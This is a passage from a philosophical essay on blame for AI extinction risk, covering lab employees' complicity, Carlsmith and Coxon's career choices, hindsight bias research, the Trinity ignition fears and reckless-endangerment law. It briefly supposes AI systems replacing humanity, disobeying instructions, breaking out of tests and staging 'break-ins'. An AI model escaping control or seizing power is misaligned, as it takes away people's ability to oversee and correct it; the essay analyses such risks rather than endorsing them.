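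Pauer-Studer thinks this answer depends too much on psychology, because some people can deceive themselves into seeing their job as separate from its purpose. She would instead ask whether a person can coherently describe the job as harmless, given what the institution does. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. Even if he saw himself as an honest judge, his role depended on the SS's own principles. An AI company is nothing like the SS, and much of what it sells is useful, so her test counts against its staff only if their own jobs make no sense apart from the dangerous project. That is plausible for someone who trains the most powerful models, but much less so for someone who runs the payroll.

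Under Kutz's principle, people can be complicit only in a wrong or a harm. If the laboratory's gamble was justified and did no harm, Iris is not complicit in anything. Leo's start-up harmed nobody, so the principle applies to him only if setting out to build such a system was already wrong. The principle also determines only what people must answer for, not how much blame they deserve.

### What one in ten million adds up to

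Those who dislike the idea of collective blame can still look at what Iris does by herself. Suppose her work raises the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, it adds

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 expected deaths.

Suppose also that her laboratory employs 1,000 people and that its project, like Owen's, carries a 10% risk. Her contribution to that risk then depends heavily on how we count it.

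| What we count | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The whole project | 10% of 8 billion | 800 million |
| Iris's equal share among 1,000 staff | 800 million ÷ 1,000 | 800,000 |
| The difference her work makes | 8 billion ÷ 10 million | 800 |
| The difference she makes if an equally good candidate would have replaced her | None | 0 |

The calculation shows that playing a tiny part in a project is not by itself a defence. A careless driver who runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing one pedestrian adds 0.001 expected deaths. If the one-in-ten-million figure is right, Iris adds 800,000 times as many.

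This figure does not show that she is as blameworthy as someone who kills 800 people. Her work changes whether humanity survives in only about one in ten million cases. The figure also leaves out the benefits of her work. If she helps bring forward cures that will save a million people a year, getting them seven hours sooner would save about 800 lives. Nobody can measure one employee's effect on the risk this precisely, and she might just as well be lowering it by one in ten million, which would save 800 lives on average.

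The last row of the table is a reason to take Kutz seriously. Iris makes no difference if a good replacement is available, but a large one if the laboratory is short of staff. It would be strange if her blame depended on how many other people applied.

### Capability work and safety work

Capability work makes AI systems more powerful, while safety work tries to keep them under human control. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* distinguishes grades of complicity that help explain why these roles should be treated separately. People who share a plan and carry out different parts of it are cooperating. People who merely contribute do something that could help others do wrong. Those who are only close to the wrongdoers, say because they work in the same building, contribute nothing to the harm, even if the association is unsavoury.

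A capability researcher at a laboratory that aims to build superintelligence usually shares that aim. If he thinks the risk of humanity's replacement is 10%, his best defence is that the world is safer with his employer in the lead. A safety researcher can reject the aim and still contribute to it. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, and a respected safety team can make a reckless company look responsible.

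Suppose a safety researcher thinks her work has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. In a population of 8 billion, that change in risk equals 800 expected deaths, so on average she saves 0.6 × 800 − 0.4 × 800 = 160 lives. If the chances were even, she would save none. Her job title therefore does not justify her work, and she needs a reason to think it helps more than it harms. But if she looks carefully for such a reason and reaches the wrong answer, she has a better excuse than a colleague who knowingly makes the system more dangerous.

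Chance can also decide who does which job. Iris might have asked to join the safety team and gone into capability work because the safety team was full. That would be bad luck, but she could still have turned the capability work down. Conversely, someone who took a safety job only because it was the first one offered deserves less credit than we might assume from the job.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

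In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker where he had studied AI risk for almost seven years, to join Anthropic. His new job was to help write the document that sets out how the company's AI model, Claude, should behave.

He accepts much of the case against going. He gives the technology a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in humanity's extinction or disempowerment. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He does not think cures and economic growth currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and the only viable justification he sees is that someone else might build it anyway. He also does not think anyone has an adequate plan for building it safely. The most promising plan he knows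 of is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem.

His reasons for joining mostly concern what he can add. The work suits his skills, and he expects to learn a lot from seeing a leading company up close. He thinks these companies are well placed to do some useful things, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. He believes, without much confidence, that Anthropic does more good than harm. Even if it doesn't, he thinks a particular person's work there could still be good. He admits that most of the danger of losing control of AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would help less.

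Someone can consistently believe that no company should be allowed to risk humanity's replacement by AI and still join one that does, just as someone who thinks no country should have nuclear weapons can work on preventing accidental launches. But the comparison holds only if Carlsmith's work prevents more danger than it creates, and making Claude well-behaved may add to the danger by helping Anthropic sell it.

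Carlsmith says that everyone who chooses to work at Anthropic should face the danger directly, and he does not make Miriam's excuse. This honesty counts in his favour, but it also makes it harder to deny that he participates intentionally. If Anthropic's gamble is wrong, Carlsmith is accountable for his part in it under Kutz's principle, and he has to argue that joining was justified anyway.

Greg Colbourn, commenting on the post, said it read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. He thought Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing such companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were. Carlsmith does support global limits on AI development, and thinks people inside companies can help bring them about. But he deliberately leaves out the details of what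 else he might have done, which makes it hard for others to assess his decision.

An automated review that another reader posted raised a more troubling possibility, that people who worry about AI safety may systematically talk themselves into joining the laboratories they fear. To guard against bias, Carlsmith secured the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and he intends to stay financially comfortable with leaving. These measures may protect his judgment while he works there, but they cannot show that he was unbiased when he decided to join.

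### Coxon's reasons for leaving

Ten months after Carlsmith's choice, Jacob Coxon made the opposite one and resigned from Anthropic, a decision Hubinger and Marks publicly backed. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic knowledge, which makes his job capability work.

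Coxon and Carlsmith made different choices, but they agree on much. In posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Coxon calls the race an arrogant gamble that should not start from a private company's internal Slack chat. He thought it would take extraordinary confidence to conclude that there was no better path. Carlsmith also thinks private companies should not be taking this gamble, but he believes he can do some good from inside one.

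If all that counts is the difference he makes, Coxon may have achieved little by leaving. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he acknowledged his resignation would not slow the race on its own. Kutz's principle gives him a reason to leave even if the race does not slow, because he stops taking part in what he thinks is wrong. His public appeal to other researchers could also have an effect, but that depends on how they respond, just as the effect of the soldier's refusal depends on his comrades.

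In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon says he left Anthropic before any of his equity there vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he had worked there for four of the six months required for vesting, and that he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. He could give it up by resigning only because he was new, whereas an equally worried colleague whose shares had vested could not have done so simply by resigning.

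Leaving does not cancel Coxon's three years of capability work. His blame for that work depends on what he believed at the time and what his evidence supported. The Free Press Journal reports that Coxon told Axios he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He complained instead that competition could push teams to cut corners.

### What could still change

Suppose a successor to Claude replaces humanity in 2030. People who think outcomes affect blame might say that this makes both men more blameworthy, and perhaps Coxon more than Carlsmith, because Coxon worked on making models more powerful. If a rival's system did it instead, both might escape most of that extra blame. But neither man controls which company's system fails first. It is hard to believe that Coxon's blame for work he did in 2024 should depend on what strangers decide years after he left.

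If Carlsmith's work helped prevent a disaster, everyone would have reason to be glad he joined. But that wouldn't justify his decision in retrospect, just as cured diseases wouldn't justify Owen's.

New evidence can still change what Carlsmith ought to do next. He says he will treat it as a strong reason to leave if he cannot write as he wants to, and that if joining proves to be a mistake, he aims to admit it and go. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, asked what conditions would make that a good idea. Carlsmith needs an answer, because without one he could always decide that the time had not yet come. If he stays after his reasons for being there no longer hold, he will be to blame for that new choice, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Coxon would also be making a new choice if he went back to building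 more powerful models.

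## How should survivors judge a risk that did not come true?

Suppose that in 2036, ten years after Owen's project ended safely, the members of an official inquiry have to decide whether he should have taken part in it. They want to judge him by the evidence he had at the time, but they know that AI did not replace humanity. Psychologists have found that knowing an outcome affects people's judgments even when they try to ignore it.

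### Knowing how the story ends

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about. One described a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the description. Others also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, but different groups read different endings, so most read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each of four endings had been, given the description.

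| Ending | Average estimate from students who read no ending | Average estimate from students who read that this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used four events and ran six versions of the experiment, which gave him 24 comparisons like these. In all 24, students thought an outcome had been more likely if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

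The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkas won rated it at 4.11. The outcome could also change how later judges see the AI break-ins of July 2026. In Ruth's world they would look like an obvious warning, and in Owen's like early faults that engineers soon fixed.

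Telling people to ignore the outcome did not help much. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked another group to guess what students who did not know the outcome had said, their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. Owen might therefore sincerely tell the inquiry that he had put the risk at 3% when his estimate had been higher.

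The original experiment may be less reliable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate it. A 2021 attempt with 890 participants succeeded, but attempts from 2024 and 2025 failed. But other experiments have found similar effects, so an inquiry would be rash to assume it was immune to them.

### Knowing the odds as well

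Even people who know the right probability can let the outcome affect their judgment of a decision. To test this, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions to 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania, told them the odds, and asked them to rate each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead.

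The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the decision and the odds were the same in both versions. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, the average difference was 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated the successful decisions more highly.

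A patient's death may have made the students doubt the 8% figure, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment about gambles, in which participants were to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. A man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. People rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 participants, each of whom read only one version. The effect of the outcome was larger than in the original, with Cohen's *d* between 0.77 and 1.1. It also appeared among participants who said outcomes should not count.

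None of this refutes the view that Ruth is more blameworthy than Owen. Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of the thinking behind a decision, and they allow that people may have good reasons to let outcomes affect punishment. But someone who blames Ruth more should check that they are not also judging her reasoning to be worse, since it was identical to Owen's.

Baron and Hershey also observe that usually nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. Owen's inquiry is therefore unlikely to meet.

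### How the outcome reaches blame

If it did meet, it would see only one of the two outcomes. Kneer and Machery found that most people blame a lucky and an unlucky person equally when they can compare the two. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten further experiments, with 2,043 participants, that tested how people judge when they can't make that comparison and whether anything reduces the outcome's influence on them.

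In the main story, Ms Russel houses fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She believes it will not flood this year, so she spends the money for flood barriers on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

The pattern matched the one Kneer and Machery had found. Participants who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely, so they considered Ms Russel more negligent and blamed her more. Judgments about probability and negligence explained only about a third of the effect on punishment.

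Kneer and Skoczeń then tried several ways of reducing the effect, which the table gives as Cohen's *d*.

| What participants did | Effect of the deaths on blame | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the chance of a flood before reading the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which one had happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

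Having participants make an estimate first did not significantly improve their judgments. Giving them the expert's figure did the most to correct their judgments of probability and negligence, which no longer differed significantly between the two versions. But more than half of the participants still put the chance above 5%, and a small effect on blame remained. Real inquiries into AI would also struggle to find an expert whose figure everyone trusted.

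Kneer and Skoczeń regard the shift in probability as a bias, because most people who read both versions side by side give both farms about the same risk. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a perfect reasoner who read both stories would also rate the farms alike. That reader would know that one of two similar farms flooded, which is evidence about both, whereas a reader who sees only the flooded farm's story has different evidence. Nobes et al. (2023) also find that outcomes affect blame mainly through judgments of negligence, and they ask whether hindsight bias or more rational updating explains this. To answer that, we need to know how much an outcome *should* change an estimate.

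### What survival proves

Suppose the inquiry has two safety analyses of Owen's project, one putting the risk of replacement at 1% and the other at 30%. Before considering the outcome, the inquiry has equal confidence in both, so its average estimate is 15.5%.

If the lower figure was right, humanity had a 99% chance of coming through, and if the higher one was right, a 70% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the inquiry's new confidence in the lower figure:

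(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.59

The average estimate is now 0.59 × 1% + 0.41 × 30%, or about 13%. Survival is therefore weak evidence that the project was fairly safe, because humanity would probably have survived whichever analysis was right. A catastrophe would have been much more informative, raising confidence in the higher figure from 50% to about 97%.

If hindsight shifted the inquiry's estimate as much as it shifted the estimates of Fischhoff's students, the inquiry's estimate would fall by 10.8 percentage points, to under 5%. The evidence supports less than a quarter of that drop. The real shift may well be smaller than 10.8 points, because survival was always the more likely outcome, and Fischhoff found that hindsight has more effect when the reported outcome is improbable.

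A long run of safe projects would be much stronger evidence. If nine projects shared the same unknown risk and all ended safely, the inquiry could be about 96% confident that the risk was 1% each time, which it couldn't be after only one.

The inquiry's 13% is the best estimate in 2036 of how dangerous the project had been, but the inquiry should judge Owen by his evidential probability while he was working. If the two analyses were all the evidence he had, that probability was 15.5%, and no later event can lower it. Humanity's survival has taken 2.5 points off the estimate, but this should not reduce his blame, just as the 13.5 points that a catastrophe would add should not increase Ruth's.

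### The judges who would not be there

The calculation uses the inquiry's finding that humanity survived as evidence. But if the project had caused human extinction, there would have been no inquiry. Any human who asks whether humanity survived will find that it did, so it may seem that survival is not evidence and that the estimate should stay at 15.5%.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raised a similar problem about natural disasters in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Scientists estimate the risk of huge asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions partly from traces of past ones, but the worst disasters would have prevented any scientists from existing. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant impact during some period. Intelligent life is certain to appear on planets that escape, but has only a 10% chance of existing later on those that are hit. About 500 planets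 escape and have observers, while about 500 are hit, of which 50 have observers. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have a crater to find, although the true risk was 50%. If no life could follow an impact, no observer would ever find a crater, however common impacts were.

In "Anthropic Shadow", Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that people who rely on the historical record will be overconfident about their safety, especially about the most destructive events. The shadow is the part of history that people cannot observe because it would have prevented them from existing.

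The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that nobody could discover certain catastrophes in their own past, but denies that this biases estimates the way survivorship bias does. An investor shows survivorship bias if he judges all funds by those still open.

We can see why survival might still count as evidence by imagining 1,000 worlds like Owen's. In 500 of them the project carries a 1% risk of extinction, and in the other 500 it carries a 30% risk. About 495 of the safer worlds and 350 of the more dangerous ones survive, so the risk was 1% in 59% of the 845 surviving worlds. A survivor who stayed 50% confident that her world's risk was 1% would underestimate that proportion. Nobody in the 155 lost worlds is left to make this estimate, but their absence is informative because most of those worlds had the more dangerous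 project.

The philosopher John Leslie makes the same point with a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner can only observe this because he survived, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. His case is closer to Owen's than the asteroid case is, because he existed before the shots and could have worked out his chances, as people could before Owen's project ended. It is more controversial whether someone can treat her existence alone as evidence that asteroids are rare. For risks that living people run, Thomas's conclusion seems right, and the inquiry should use 13%.

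Courts see drunk drivers who killed someone as well as those who got home safely, so they can learn how dangerous drunk driving is. But anyone who reviews a gamble with human extinction will be reviewing one that humanity survived, because nobody would be left to review the others. However many such gambles people take, survivors will see a record with no extinctions, and can say, "They were worried last time too, and nothing happened." That record is some evidence that the risk is low, but after only one or two gambles it is weak evidence.

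### Judges who have lost control

If humanity permanently lost control of its future without dying out, people would still be alive to notice. So even someone who rejects Thomas's argument can learn from finding that humanity is still in charge. Suppose half of the risk in each analysis was of extinction and half was of losing control. Humanity then keeps control in 99.5% of the worlds with living human judges if the lower analysis is right (0.99/0.995), and in 82% if the higher one is (0.70/0.85). An inquiry that gave no weight to escaping extinction should still reduce its estimate of the risk from 15.5% to about 14.1%.

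Ruth could then face living accusers, but they would be badly placed to judge her fairly. Because they would be living with the consequences, the danger would seem obvious in hindsight. If AI systems ran the archives, her accusers might not be able to check what she had known. And if humanity had lost control gradually, through many people's decisions, they might disagree about whether or when that had happened.

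People who survived a risk and are still in charge can test their standards for judging it on a real case from the 1940s, when physicists seriously considered whether their own experiment might destroy the world.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of about eight physicists working on the theory of the atomic bomb at Berkeley, asked what a nuclear explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can collide, form oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. If that energy made other nuclei react, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this was a terrible possibility and took it to his superior, Arthur Compton.

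Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. Bethe says he examined the reaction and found it "just incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this. Emil Konopinski later studied the problem in much more detail at Los Alamos and, in Bethe's view, settled it. Bethe says that at the first bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, it never occurred to him that the atmosphere might ignite. He was worried that a part he had helped design would not work.

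The physicist Emilio Segrè was less calm. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, he recalls asking his colleagues before the test whether they were absolutely sure. They said they were, but he thought that "they can always make a slip". Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which has become the most famous detail of the story. Bethe says Fermi was joking to relieve the tension, so the offer is poor evidence that he thought it could happen.

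The physicist Compton supposedly put a number on the risk. He discussed it with the novelist Pearl Buck for a magazine article in 1959, and accounts differ on what he said or what the physicists had calculated. The last column of the table multiplies each figure by the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

| Account | Chance of igniting the atmosphere | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The limit often attributed to Compton | 3 in a million | 6,900 |
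| Compton's calculation, as Horgan reports it from Buck | Slightly less than 1 in 3 million | Just under 770 |
| The historian James Hershberg, for the Atomic Heritage Foundation | 3 in 10 million | 690 |
| Bethe | None | 0 |

The lower two figures are nearly the same, and the highest is about ten times as large. "Three in one million" and "one in three million" are easy to confuse, so a copying error may explain much of the difference. It is also unclear what the number represented. In the first version, it is the highest risk Compton would accept, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. In the others, it is the calculated risk.

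Bethe rejected all of this. When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of ignition. In the 1991 interview he gave a different explanation, saying that Compton had never seen the calculations and so was still haunted by the idea. Both explanations could be true, but only the second implies that Compton was worried.

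Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the technical argument in the Los Alamos report LA-602. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of very hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, so a reaction that started should die out. This kind of argument doesn't naturally produce odds, which is a reason to doubt that the famous figure of three in a million came from it.

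But the report sounds less certain than Bethe. It says that a self-sustaining reaction is not "likely". Häggström notes that its last sentence calls "further work on the subject highly desirable" because the argument is complex and satisfactory experimental foundations are lacking. He concludes that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that the test was safe.

The dates weaken that conclusion a little. LA-602 is from 1946, the year after the test. By then several atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere, so its call for more work may have concerned the much larger weapons that Teller wanted to build. If the same doubts were on paper in July 1945, they count against the decision. Otherwise, a later judge has to rely on people's memories, and everyone quoted here was recalling the test after it had ended safely.

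### The reaction nobody counted

Segrè feared that physicists could calculate everything and still encounter something they had never imagined. This happened in the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it was equal to about 15 million. They had treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, as practically inert. But fast neutrons turned some of it into tritium, which fed the fusion reaction.

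Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died later that year. The planners had some warning that the winds were becoming less favourable, so the mistake about lithium was not the only thing that went wrong.

Castle Bravo shows that capable nuclear physicists could overlook an important reaction, and that the error could make the result more dangerous. But it happened after 1945, so nobody could have used it as evidence then. The physicists had made an earlier error, though, in the same discussions that raised the worry about the atmosphere. Bethe says that in 1942 the group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and later found that this is very difficult. The correction was reassuring, because ignition was harder than they had thought, but it should still have made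 them less sure of their understanding of fusion and less willing to rely on a single line of argument.

The calculation about the atmosphere was not necessarily as likely to fail as the one about Castle Bravo, because an argument that leaves a wide margin can survive an error that ruins a precise forecast. The lithium mistake made the Castle Bravo explosion about two and a half times as large as predicted. Errors of that size, or much larger ones, might or might not have turned the net energy loss calculated in LA-602 into a gain. A judge would want to know whether the physicists had considered this before the test, and what they had concluded.

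### Three ways to judge the physicists

If we judge the physicists only by what happened, they deserve no blame for the risk they took. Their responsibility for Hiroshima and Nagasaki is a separate question. By the same standard, the planners of Castle Bravo deserve much more blame, although they too relied on a calculation they believed.

If we judge them by the risk they imposed, the verdict depends on which probability we use. Given all the facts of physics, the chance of igniting the atmosphere was zero, so the test was like Beth's blank, which could never have hurt Adam. But if Compton really believed in a risk of up to three in a million, he approved that risk on behalf of everyone on Earth, who could not consent because the project was secret.

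According to Buck, he also said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Taken literally, that rules out taking even a tiny chance of ending humanity. By July 1945, a Nazi victory was no longer the alternative, because Germany had surrendered in May.

The evidence each man held gives a third set of verdicts.

| Basis for judgment | Bethe | Compton, if Buck reported him correctly |
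|---|---|---|
| What happened | Nothing to answer for | Nothing to answer for |
| Risk given all the facts | None | None |
| Risk he believed he was imposing | None | Up to 3 in a million, on everyone |
| Evidence he held | Good calculations, though perhaps not good enough for certainty | Weaker, since he had not seen those calculations |

Bethe is in much the same position as Hugo, whose low estimate rested on good evidence. If Bethe was at fault, it was for being completely certain. Compton looks worse. He was deciding whether to risk the world, and his own staff had done the relevant calculations, so he ought to have read them or had somebody independent explain them to him. Segrè asked the right question and got an answer. He had no power to stop the test, and his remaining worry was reasonable.

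Judging by the evidence seems fairest, and by that standard the physicists as a group were not reckless. They noticed the danger themselves, had able people investigate it, and did not go ahead on a hunch. But they had no check by people outside the project.

The safe explosion does little to support this verdict. Bombs of that size either could ignite the atmosphere or couldn't, so one safe test showed that they couldn't, but not that anyone had been entitled to be sure beforehand. If the evidence had supported a 10% risk, the test would still have had a 90% chance of ending safely.

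For the same reason, Trinity is a poor precedent for Owen, though his defenders may cite it as a case where physicists worried about destroying the world, went ahead anyway, and were right to. The physicists went ahead after most of them had concluded that the danger was not real. Owen has looked at the evidence, still thinks there is a 10% chance of replacement, and goes ahead. To be in Bethe's position, he would need an argument that lowered his own estimate to almost nothing.

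### What to write down beforehand

People judging the case still cannot establish what Compton thought, because his figure comes from an interview he gave fourteen years after the test, which someone else reported. Bethe's memory was also unreliable, since in 1991 he guessed that Compton had given the interview in 1947 or 1948, more than ten years too early. A dated note from July 1945 would have been better evidence than all the later recollections together.

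Owen and his colleagues could leave better evidence by each writing down an estimate of the risk before the project reaches a dangerous stage. They could specify the event and period each estimate covers, so that no judge mistakes a forecast about the whole industry for one about this project. If the evidence doesn't support a single number, a range is more honest.

The reasons for a risk estimate matter more than the number. If Nadia's file records why she put the risk at 0.01%, a later judge can see whether she had read the safety reports and where she went wrong. The file should also list the findings that would have made her stop.

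The record should cover dissent separately, because people's memories of it will depend on the outcome. After a safe ending, colleagues who objected will seem to have been wrong, and people will forget them or remember them as cranks, while after a catastrophe everyone may remember having had doubts. The record should state who objected, what they said, who answered them, who made the final decision and what alternatives the team considered, including delay.

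If researchers expect judges to use their risk estimates against them, they will write down low ones or none at all. The inquiry can discourage this by treating a missing estimate as a failure of care and by giving credit for an honest one. Someone outside the company should keep a copy of each estimate so that nobody can change it later.

Records also let survivors test the judgment of the people who wrote them. One safe project can't show whether 10% was a good estimate, but the same researchers can forecast smaller events, such as whether a model will break out of a test within the next six months. If things that Nadia calls nearly impossible keep happening, her 0.01% estimate deserves little trust.

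An inquiry into a medical decision could guard against outcome bias by not telling reviewers whether the patient lived. Nobody can do this for extinction, because every reviewer knows that humanity survived. The best substitute is to ask outsiders for a verdict before the system runs. They would read the estimates, reasons and objections, and state whether going ahead is acceptable and who would be at fault if it is not. They would have to judge Ruth and Owen alike, because nothing distinguishes the two at that point. If Ruth's project then killed everyone, the outsiders' verdict on her would be the only one, because nobody would be left to give another.

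## Should anyone be punished or condemned for a catastrophe that did not happen?

If outsiders found Owen at fault before the system ran, they would still have to decide whether anyone should punish or publicly condemn him. Doing either would hurt him, so it needs a better justification than a private opinion that he acted badly. Courts have long dealt with people who endanger others and by luck harm no one, but the law does not treat them consistently.

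### One shot, three crimes

*State v. Smith*, an Oregon case, quotes a 1970 commentary on the state's proposed criminal code. In the commentary's example, a man fires recklessly into a crowd with no specific intent to injure or kill. If somebody dies, he is guilty of murder. If the bullet only wounds somebody, the crime is assault, and if it hits nobody, he has only committed the offence of recklessly endangering another person. Tort law, under which people sue for compensation, depends on luck even more. Zipursky points out in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that a negligent driver who injures nobody is not liable at all.

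Courts also usually punish attempted murder less than murder. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal should get a lighter sentence because his plan happened to fail, when he "may be equally dangerous and equally wicked" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The *Model Penal Code* partly meets his challenge by giving most attempts the same grade as the completed crime, though it still grades attempts at murder and other crimes of the highest grade lower. Hawaii adopted a similar rule in 1972 but made an exception only for murder, according to the commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Grading of criminal attempt* (1972).

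The law could also record the outcome in the label of the crime without changing the sentence. *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* argues that an outcome can make a defendant culpable for a worse wrong, and that the label should reflect this. Someone who accepts Zimmerman's distinction could agree, since the label would show the scope of a person's responsibility while the sentence would reflect its degree.

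None of the rules on attempts applies to Owen, because an attempt requires intent. *Mens Rea of Criminal Attempts* gives the example of someone who drives recklessly to catch a flight and kills nobody. The law may punish her driving, but she has not attempted to kill anyone. Owen is in the same position, so endangerment offences might apply to him instead.

More than two thirds of American states have an offence of reckless endangerment. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person*, for example, makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's commentary, a general offence of this kind makes it unnecessary to pass a special law for each dangerous instrument or act.

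Some states also have a more serious offence of risking a catastrophe. In New Jersey, recklessly creating a risk of widespread injury is a crime "even if no such injury or damage occurs", according to the jury instructions in the New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005). Serious injury to five people is enough to count as widespread. In Pennsylvania, recklessly risking a catastrophe is a third-degree felony and recklessly causing one is a second-degree felony, so Ruth's crime would be one grade more serious than Owen's.

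Pennsylvania's supreme court has read this offence broadly. It upheld the convictions of men who dumped industrial waste into a borehole that drained into the Susquehanna River. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), creating a risk of widespread injury was enough to convict them, even though the government had contained much of the pollution. The court compared them to a driver who speeds through a red light with a bus full of children and hits nothing. It later held that the offence covers any means that could cause a catastrophe, which on the face of it might include an AI system.

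A prosecutor would find Owen's case much harder to prove. The court did not require expert evidence about the river because waste covered it from bank to bank, and anyone can see the danger of running a red light. But experts disagree about the danger from Owen's system. Jurors would also have to decide whether the risk was justifiable, a question that has divided philosophers.

*Causing or Risking Climate Catastrophe* (Regunberg, Braman and Arkush) argues that prosecutors could use the Pennsylvania law against fossil fuel companies. It relies partly on a case about a pier in Philadelphia. Engineers warned the pier's operators that it might collapse, but the operators hid the damage and kept inviting customers until it fell and killed three people. The paper says oil companies likewise knew about climate change and misled the public. Its argument would apply more easily to an AI company that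 hid alarming test results than to one whose staff openly put the risk at 10%.

### Lewis's lottery

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis offers an unusual defence of punishing by results. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill him. Dee hits and Dum misses, so Dee gets the death penalty and Dum a short prison sentence.

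Lewis first rejects several familiar explanations. One is that success is evidence of a more wholehearted attempt. He agrees that wholehearted attempts deserve more punishment, but thinks success is very unreliable evidence of them. Even if older criminals were more wholehearted on average, and age were a better guide than success, it would still be unjust to give them longer sentences because of their age.

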